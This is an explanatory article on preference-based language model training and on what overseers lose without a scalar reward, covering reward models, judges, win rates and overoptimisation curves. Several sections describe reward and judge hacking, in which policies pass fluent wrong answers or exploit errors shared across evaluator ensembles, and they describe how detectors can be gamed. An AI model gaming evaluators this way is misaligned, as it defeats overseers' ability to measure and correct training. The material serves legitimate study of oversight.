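# Oversight costs of dropping a scalar reward in preference-based training

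## Reward scores, preference models and judges

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes late in the making of a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection and, usually, to imitate good sample answers. People or a second language model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the winners more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before preference training, called the reference policy, serves as a baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

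The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the judgements to train a scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt and one response and returns one number. It then trains the policy against that number. Newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons and never assign a number to an individual response. The number was introduced for training, but the people who oversee training also plot it, inspect it response by response, and set limits on it. Without it, each of these tasks becomes harder or changes in meaning.

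### From comparisons to a score

Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that comparisons are collected because people and models can tell which of two answers is better well before they can write the better one. Some annotators instead rate each answer from 1 to 5, but almost every developer trains on pairs and reduces even a graded verdict such as "much better" to a winner and a loser.

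The usual bridge from winners and losers to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that every response y has a score r(y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88.

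Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a network has to learn them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the common design: a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training shows the network pairs with a known winner and computes a loss, a penalty for bad predictions:

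loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the network scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the loser two points above the winner, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores, most strongly where the order is wrong. Developers then freeze the reward model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty on KL divergence to limit the policy's drift.

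The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the network scores the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.2 for one prompt, adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 1, the predicted probability at 0.73, and the loss unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. The scores for each prompt therefore include an arbitrary constant. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier teams fixed it by convention, shifting scores so that they averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

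A real network returns a definite level for each prompt, and that level may be sensible, but no comparison in the training data tested it. A similar problem arises within a prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. If no chain of comparisons links two kinds of response, the data don't determine their relative scores.

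Average reward can still be compared across training steps despite the free constant. Once the reward model is frozen, each prompt keeps the same constant at step 0 and at step 1,000, so the constants cancel when the same prompts are used at both steps. The difference measures how much the policy has improved, as scored by this reward model.

### Models that only compare

A preference model reads a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred. It gives neither response a score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, require only that the two directions agree:

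P(y beats z) = 1 − P(z beats y)

They read the number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Averaging it over the responses of two policies gives the probability that one policy beats the other.

A Bradley-Terry model is a very restricted kind of preference model. It gives each response a score, and the log-odds that one response beats another, called the margin, is the difference between their scores. The margin of y1 over y3 must therefore equal the margin of y1 over y2 plus the margin of y2 over y3. For eight responses to a prompt, a Bradley-Terry model has seven free parameters, because adding the same constant to all eight scores changes no margin. A general preference model has 28, one for each pair of responses.

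A preference model can be a network trained on human choices or a judge, which is a language model whose verdicts serve as reward. A pointwise judge rates one response and a pairwise judge compares two. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known pairwise prompt that instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers, though order and length may still influence the verdict. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of calls to a pairwise model grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight responses need eight scores but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

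The best-known argument for dropping a scalar reward, despite the drawbacks for oversight, is that preferences can be cyclic. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. A population's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example from voting theory. One third of a population ranks three responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, another third ranks them y2, y3, y1, and the last third ranks them y3, y1, y2. Then y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by two to one. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, some reward model can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if there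 is no such cycle. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the populations had a cycle.

They also prove that, under standard models of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. One cycle among a thousand responses rules out a perfect fit, but a reward model's scores might still order nearly all the pairs correctly.

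Language-model judges sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers and found such three-way cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent triples on about 4 to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 21 to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of this inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over many instructions, using both answer orders, they found no three-way cycles among the 20 models they ranked.

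Preferences can also be incompatible with a scalar score without forming a full cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a condition that every model made of fixed scores plus independent noise must satisfy: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as either of those. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores fit, even though the preferences aren't circular. For every language model and dataset tested, the preferences violated the condition by more than sampling noise explains.

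Mixed populations cause problems for reward models even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, almost equal in size, who prefer different responses. A reward model gives one response slightly more reward, and a fully trained policy then produces only that response. A slight shift in the group sizes makes the policy switch to a different one. They instead seek a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. This policy spreads its probability over all three responses and changes smoothly with the population.

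A preference model's output does not distinguish between groups of annotators. An output of 0.67 could mean that all annotators mildly prefer one response, or that two thirds are certain it is better and one third are certain it is worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the types of annotator who produced them, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

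Comparing responses may also train better policies than rating them individually. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that pointwise ratings bunch together late in training and so hardly distinguish between responses. On a benchmark of research reports, a policy trained on win rates among its own responses scored 46.25 after one pass through the data, against 42.79 for the best pointwise method. After a second pass the two were about level (50.57 against 50.71), although the paper's own tournament scheme reached 55.09. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied both the rewards and the final grades, which makes all these figures a little less convincing.

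*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its method scored 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's answers, while a comparable method with a scalar reward scored 41.9%. But the method changes several things at once. In the same comparison, an older self-play algorithm did slightly worse with a preference model of the same size (39.5%) than with Bradley-Terry scores (42.6%). The case for greater flexibility is sound in theory, but the practical benefit seems to depend a good deal on the algorithm used.

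### A cycle of three responses

To see how a score represents a preference cycle, suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 0.7, and annotators compare each pair equally often.

In the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its wins in the data. Response y1 wins 0.7 of its comparisons with y2 and 0.3 of those with y3, a total of 1.0. By symmetry, the other two also total 1.0. Only equal scores, which predict 0.5 + 0.5 for each response, match these totals, because if the scores differed, the top-scoring response would have a predicted total above 1.0. So all three responses get the same score, and the model predicts that each has a 0.5 chance of winning any comparison.

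The average loss of that fit is 0.693, the same as guessing. A preference model that returns 0.7 for the right pairs gets 0.611. Huang and colleagues show that margins split uniquely into a difference of scores and a purely cyclic remainder. In this example, the score part is zero, so the margins are entirely cyclic.

The equal scores also depend on which pairs the annotators compared. If they had never compared y3 with y1, the fit would put y1 above y2 and y2 above y3, by 0.85 each time. It would then predict that y1 beats y3 with probability 0.84, when the true probability is 0.3. Munos and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with reward models, because a response's score is an implicit comparison with the other responses in the training data, so changing the data can change the score. An ideal preference model has no such dependence, although one trained on limited data will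 still be poor on pairs unlike those in its training data.

### Measuring against an anchor

Without a score, the obvious way to put a number on a policy is to choose one fixed opponent, the anchor, and count how often the policy's responses beat the anchor's according to a stated judge. This is the anchor win rate. It looks like a score and people often treat it as one. The cycle shows the difficulty. Take three policies, each of which always gives one of the three responses:

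| Anchor | Win rate of y1 | Win rate of y2 | Win rate of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| y2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| y3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Response y2 looks far better than y1 when y3 is the anchor they are compared against, scoring 0.7 to y1's 0.3. The order reverses when y2 is the anchor, because y1 scores 0.7 and y2 scores 0.5 against itself. Neither anchor is wrong, but the scores measure performance against different responses.

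Real rankings shift in the same way, though less. Xu and colleagues found that the order of models on AlpacaEval changed with the choice of baseline, for instance between Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus. They instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which reintroduces a scalar score for each model. Correlation with human rankings rose from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another.

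An anchor that is too strong or too weak can also distort rankings, even without a cycle. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as anchors, using five judges and over 850,000 comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation with human opinion ranged from 0.58 for the best anchor to 0.32 for the worst, OpenAI's o3. o3 was also the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 test prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Mid-ranked models made the best anchors, and the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

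This matters for training because the most convenient anchor is the reference policy, which a trained policy soon beats almost every time. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the RLHF policy beat the reference policy 99.0% of the time and one of their game-trained policies beat it 98.2% of the time. When the two trained policies were compared directly, the game-trained policy won 59.8% of the time. Someone who compared each policy only with the reference would have judged them equal or ranked the RLHF policy higher.

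### Why the win rate stands still

Many of the newer methods have no fixed anchor in training. They compare the policy's responses with others from the same policy, which determines the average result in advance.

A policy compared with itself always has a win rate of 0.5. If two responses, y and z, are drawn independently from the same policy, y is as likely to beat z as z is to beat y, and the two probabilities sum to one. The results table of Munos and colleagues shows 0.500 wherever a policy is compared with itself.

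The same holds exactly, with no averaging over luck, inside a group. Let the policy write K responses to a prompt and let a judge compare every pair. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each hands out one point: all to the winner, or half each for a tie. Each response takes part in K − 1 comparisons, so its win rate is its points divided by K − 1. The mean win rate in the group is then

[K(K − 1)/2] / [K(K − 1)] = 1/2

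The average score does not depend on the quality of the responses. Eight responses average 0.5 whether all of them are terrible, all are excellent, or all use the same trick to fool the judge.

The argument assumes that the judge's verdict on a pair does not depend on the order in which it reads the two responses. If a judge picks the first of two identical answers 60% of the time, and the training code puts each response first when computing its win rate, the mean for a group of identical answers is 0.6 instead of 0.5 because of the judge's bias. Xu and colleagues query the judge in both orders and average the results, which brings the mean back to 0.5.

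A policy can learn from a reward whose average never changes, because it learns from the differences between responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each one's reward, and makes the responses above the mean more likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of comparison between responses moves reward from one to another without changing the total, so it cannot change the group's mean reward. GRPO still learns from these comparisons, and weights them slightly more, by a factor of K/(K − 1).

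Developers can't see progress in the mean win rate because it is one half even before they subtract it. GRPO also subtracts the mean, but it uses scalar rewards, so developers can log their mean first.

This kind of training run therefore has no rising reward curve to track. Yang and colleagues, whose tournament rewards are also relative to the group, write that the reward curve "cannot be used as a reliable convergence indicator". They used it only to check that the reward computation was behaving normally, and judged progress by tests outside training. As a substitute, Umer and colleagues built a monitor that tracks how much each of their preference model's three axes contributes to the variation between responses. If one axis dominates, they take this as a sign that the policy is exploiting it, and the monitor reduces that axis's weight and tightens the limit on drift. This could catch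 a policy that has merely become wordier, for example, but it would miss an error common to all three axes, because their shares of the variation would not change.

### What overseers do with a score

A score serves oversight in three ways: detection, auditing and cut-offs.

To detect when a run has gone wrong, overseers plot the mean reward, the proxy that training optimises, beside a better measure of quality, the gold. If the proxy keeps climbing while the gold stalls or falls, the run shows overoptimisation. When the policy gains reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors, researchers call it reward hacking, or preference hacking if the evaluator is a preference model. Self-play removes the proxy curve from this plot. An anchor win rate can replace it, but this requires extra judging and the result depends on the anchor.

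Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one benefit of a separate reward model is that people can evaluate it in isolation. An auditor can take one response, lengthen it or add a compliment to the user, and measure how much the score changes. An auditor can also test a preference model in isolation, but has to choose a second response for every test, and the result may depend on that choice.

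A cut-off applies a score to single responses, for instance to filter training data or hold back a weak answer. Lambert's textbook lists reranking, where the system writes several candidates and keeps the best, as a standard use of Bradley-Terry scores. It mentions flagging by threshold for a different kind of model, which learns from answers marked right or wrong and returns a probability of correctness. The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores makes a fixed threshold more doubtful than a ranking within one prompt. A preference model doesn't score single responses, so a cut-off would have to require, for example, that a response beat a reference answer with probability 0.6, and someone would have to supply that reference for every prompt.

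## Detecting overoptimisation with a reward score: proxy and gold curves

Training with a scalar reward model already scores every response, so the proxy curve requires no extra scoring. For the gold curve, measuring small changes in quality at dozens of points along a run takes a great many human judgements. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided collecting these judgements by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

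### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. The researchers then used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model roughly took the place of human annotators, except that the researchers could look up its score for any answer.

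They optimised against each proxy with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the weights unchanged but acts as a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in RLHF, mostly without a KL penalty.

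A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant, so Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. The proxy and gold curves therefore both start at zero, and the gap that opens between them measures how far the proxy overstates the improvement.

### The fitted curves

Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and, with enough optimisation, fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

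best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about 1,400 answers per prompt. At twice that distance, quality is back to its starting level. The reinforcement learning curve turns downward more gradually because log d grows more slowly than d.

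The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they later ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The proxy score seemed to eventually grow roughly linearly with d, but no formula they tried fitted it well.

These curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt is much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the top one was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, at 0.95 and 0.55. With more answers to choose from, the proxy score of the chosen answer can only go up, but here the gold score went down and then up again.

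Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because optimisation pushes answers beyond the range of the proxy's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. Independent random noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly means choosing answers with lucky noise, so the gold score rises by less than the proxy. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each point of proxy gain brings half a point of gold gain, however hard one optimises.

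### What model size and data changed

Larger proxies were more robust. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly enough as the proxy grew to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one changed nothing.

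Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in the two sizes compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the KL penalty only stopped that movement sooner. At any given distance, however, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores. This is the most awkward result for anyone monitoring a run, because a comparison of proxy curves would have favoured the penalised run even though its gold score was no higher at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

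KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. A proxy that works well under one method can also fail under another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several proxies, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model as gold. Three performed about equally under best-of-N, but two of those soon degraded through reward hacking under PPO, which testing only with best-of-N would not have revealed.

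*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement learning formula fits the win rates of policies trained without a reward model, so the hump is not peculiar to reward models. The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that its gold score measures how well a proxy imitates another reward model. The curves therefore leave out every error that the gold model shares with the people who trained it, such as a preference for answers that merely look right.

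### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule in which the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

They start from a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. No policy in this world can gain more than

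σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit combines two separate arguments, the first of which concerns the KL budget. A policy with no information about the scores gets the average score. Letting it move by K nats raises its score about as much as letting it pick the best of e^K random responses. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and setting n = e^K gives σ√(2K), which explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

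The data also impose a limit. M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons hold no information about other responses, so a policy that chooses an unmentioned response can expect only an average score. Even a policy that used all the information in the data could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM or so responses, so the formula for the best of n draws applies again. The lower of the two limits is the one that applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset, which compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large.

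Optimisation should therefore stop at a KL budget that grows in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one adds risk without raising the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons should raise the budget by only about 2.3 nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only 38%.

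To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a much larger gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any N. A formula using the square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks (an R² of 0.97 to 0.99), while a straight line in M accounted for only 57% for the smallest proxy. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square-root formula accounted for slightly less of the variation, about 95 to 96%.

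The exact shape is less certain than those figures suggest. Plain log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well as its square root does (0.990 against 0.992), because the two are nearly linear in each other over this range. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The optimisation was also milder than in a real training run. The researchers used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers, without reinforcement learning or human labels.

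The formula is useful for adjusting a KL limit when the dataset grows. It doesn't determine when to stop a particular run, because it leaves out the constants and nobody knows p for real prompts. It also describes a ceiling that levels off, whereas a real proxy's gold curve can drop well below it. A developer would still have to find the peak once, using gold scores, before using the formula to adjust the limit.

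### A judge's score and a fixed threshold

Pointwise judges also produce a score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose final answers a program can check. The reward came from a judge that read the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply Yes or No when asked if the solution's final answer was correct. Wang converted the judge's log-odds of Yes over No to a score between 0 and 1, using a curve fitted to answers from before reinforcement learning.

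Wang then chose a threshold for each pairing of policy and judge, at the score which 80% of the policy's correct answers reached at step 0, and kept it there for the whole run. Some wrong answers pass such a threshold from the start. For a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 3 billion, both from the Qwen2.5 family, the share was 26.5%. If F₀ is that initial share and F is the share of wrong answers that pass later on, the fooled fraction is

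h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The value of h is 0 when the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 when the judge passes every wrong answer. Late in this run F reached 0.86, so h was about 0.8. Wang defines the onset of judge hacking as the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

For this pairing, the share of answers to 200 held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Overoptimisation began at about step 26, or step 17 with a lower threshold of 0.3. The table compares five judges for the same policy. AUC, measured at step 0, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

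| Judge | AUC | Acceptance, step 0 to 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 | 25 | 0.85 |

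The onset for the Qwen 7B judge is a statistical estimate because only one of its four runs reached 0.5 before training ended. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, though the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14). Judge size alone explains little, given how much the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed.

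The wrong answers that passed were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge gave the solution 0.82, which was enough to pass.

Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward, and the 0.5B policy still made no detectable progress on held-out problems. Its failure to improve under the judges therefore was not caused by the judges, although its accuracy under correct-answer rewards ended at 0.32 rather than 0.25. The 1.5B policy is stronger evidence of a problem with the judges, because it gained 5.4 percentage points from correct-answer rewards and nothing detectable from any judge. These runs also did not show the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. The policies were exploiting errors that the judges made from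 the beginning.

The gold curve can also mislead. Under the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on its own training samples rose from 0.24 to 0.39 by step 40, well after onset. But when Wang tested the policy at step 50 on held-out problems, accuracy had risen by 0.13 for randomly sampled answers and by only 0.004 when the policy always chose its most probable next word. The policy had become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. An overseer who checked gold labels only on training samples would have seen rising accuracy while most wrong answers were getting past the judge.

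### What a rising score leaves open

Acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91, but a policy that had learned to do the sums would produce the same curve. Because the proxy rises under both real improvement and hacking, an overseer who saw only the proxy could not tell which had occurred. Even measuring the fooled fraction requires someone to know which answers are wrong.

Tracking KL divergence doesn't replace a reward score for detecting overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that KL divergence adds up every change in the policy's probabilities regardless of what the change means. A policy can pick up a flattering tone with very little increase in KL, while learning a useful new skill may increase it a lot.

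The remaining option is to compare the reward score with another measure. The most direct is gold labels on a random sample of responses. If these cost too much, developers can use a second evaluator or an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. An ensemble, a group of reward models or judges that score the same response, can provide both. If the members' scores differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong.

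### Ensembles and shared errors

If the models agree, they may still all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that analysing the scores cannot rule this out. Suppose every model in an ensemble scores a confident tone one point too high. The scores are then the same as if confident answers were one point better, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement reveals the errors that models make separately, which averaging largely removes anyway. Shared errors remain after averaging, so optimisation can exploit them, and detecting them requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption.

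Shared errors seem to be large in practice. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four was about as reliable as 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The panel cut the typical error of a single judge by less than a fifth, whereas four independent judges would have halved it. The panel may be somewhat more reliable than this, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise appears as an error shared by the whole panel.

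Ensembles help a little. On 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, choosing by the average score of five judges instead of the score of a single judge reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107 on the calibrated score scale. The share of correct choices rose by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3% of the candidates were correct, which limited how much a better panel could improve the results.

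This method requires every model in the ensemble to score every response on a common scale. An ensemble of preference models can show disagreement only about how two responses compare. A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a reward model that returns an interval for each response, and training gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. This also depends on scoring each response individually.

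### Looking inside the reward model

Another group of detectors uses the reward model's internal representation of a response, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model with a narrow internal layer and a penalty for keeping information irrelevant to the preference labels. They run the policy's responses from before reinforcement learning through this model and record the average and spread of the representations. During reinforcement learning, they measure how far each new response lies from that average, giving less weight to distance in directions where the old responses varied more. They count a response as an outlier if they would expect fewer than 1% of the old ones to lie that far out.

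With ordinary reward models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label responses with known symptoms of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point of the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the labelled responses were consistently outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the old responses. This pattern did not hold in an ordinary reward model's representations, so developers can't simply add the detector to an existing reward model.

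This distance looks useful as an alarm for a policy that drifts into strange behaviour, and it needs no gold labels during the run. However, it measures novelty, and the evidence that novelty indicates hacking comes from symptoms researchers already knew to look for. Fluent solutions with one wrong sum, like those in Wang's runs, might well stay close to the old responses. Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, which improved their policies. But the penalty also trains the policy to keep the distance small, and Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that a measure used this way can itself be gamed.

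The outlier test doesn't use the score itself, but it needs a separate representation of each response, which a preference model that reads two responses together may not produce. Some detectors don't use the evaluator at all. The survey describes one that tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops sharply when the policy starts to ignore the prompt and fall back on a template. This method would work the same way whether the reward came from a score or a comparison.

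Overseers can also have a language model read the policy's outputs during a run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on six runs in which the researchers knew when hacking had begun. General-purpose agents built on Claude Code often recognised that a policy was hacking but misjudged when the hacking began. Some reacted too early to superficial cues, and others noticed only after the shortcut had become dominant. A purpose-built detector dated the onset more accurately. It used the prompts, outputs, grading rubrics and average proxy scores, but not the labels that defined the true onset.

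## Auditing a reward model one response at a time

An auditor can look for errors in a reward model without waiting for a training run. Once developers freeze the model, it gives the same score each time the auditor enters the same prompt and response. The auditor can add or remove one feature of a response and see how the score changes, rank a large set of texts, or search for the outputs that score highest.

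Scoring each response saves the most work in ranking. Scoring n responses takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, so a thousand responses need 1,000 calls instead of 499,500.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Scoring a single response takes little compute, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) were able to rank every possible one-token answer to a question in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, including words, word fragments, bits of computer code and emoji.

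Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's about 256,000, so each ranking took that many calls. Comparing all pairs would have taken about 8.2 billion calls for Llama and 32.8 billion for Gemma. A sorting algorithm could rank the Llama tokens in about 2 million calls, but only if the preferences contained no cycles. Comparing every Llama token with one anchor would take about 128,000 calls, but the ranking could depend on which anchor was used.

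Two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first and gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for realising that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. But the Llama model's second-lowest score, −11.31, went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear unusually often in the rejected responses of the training data, and that the models learned to give them low scores even in answer to a harmless question.

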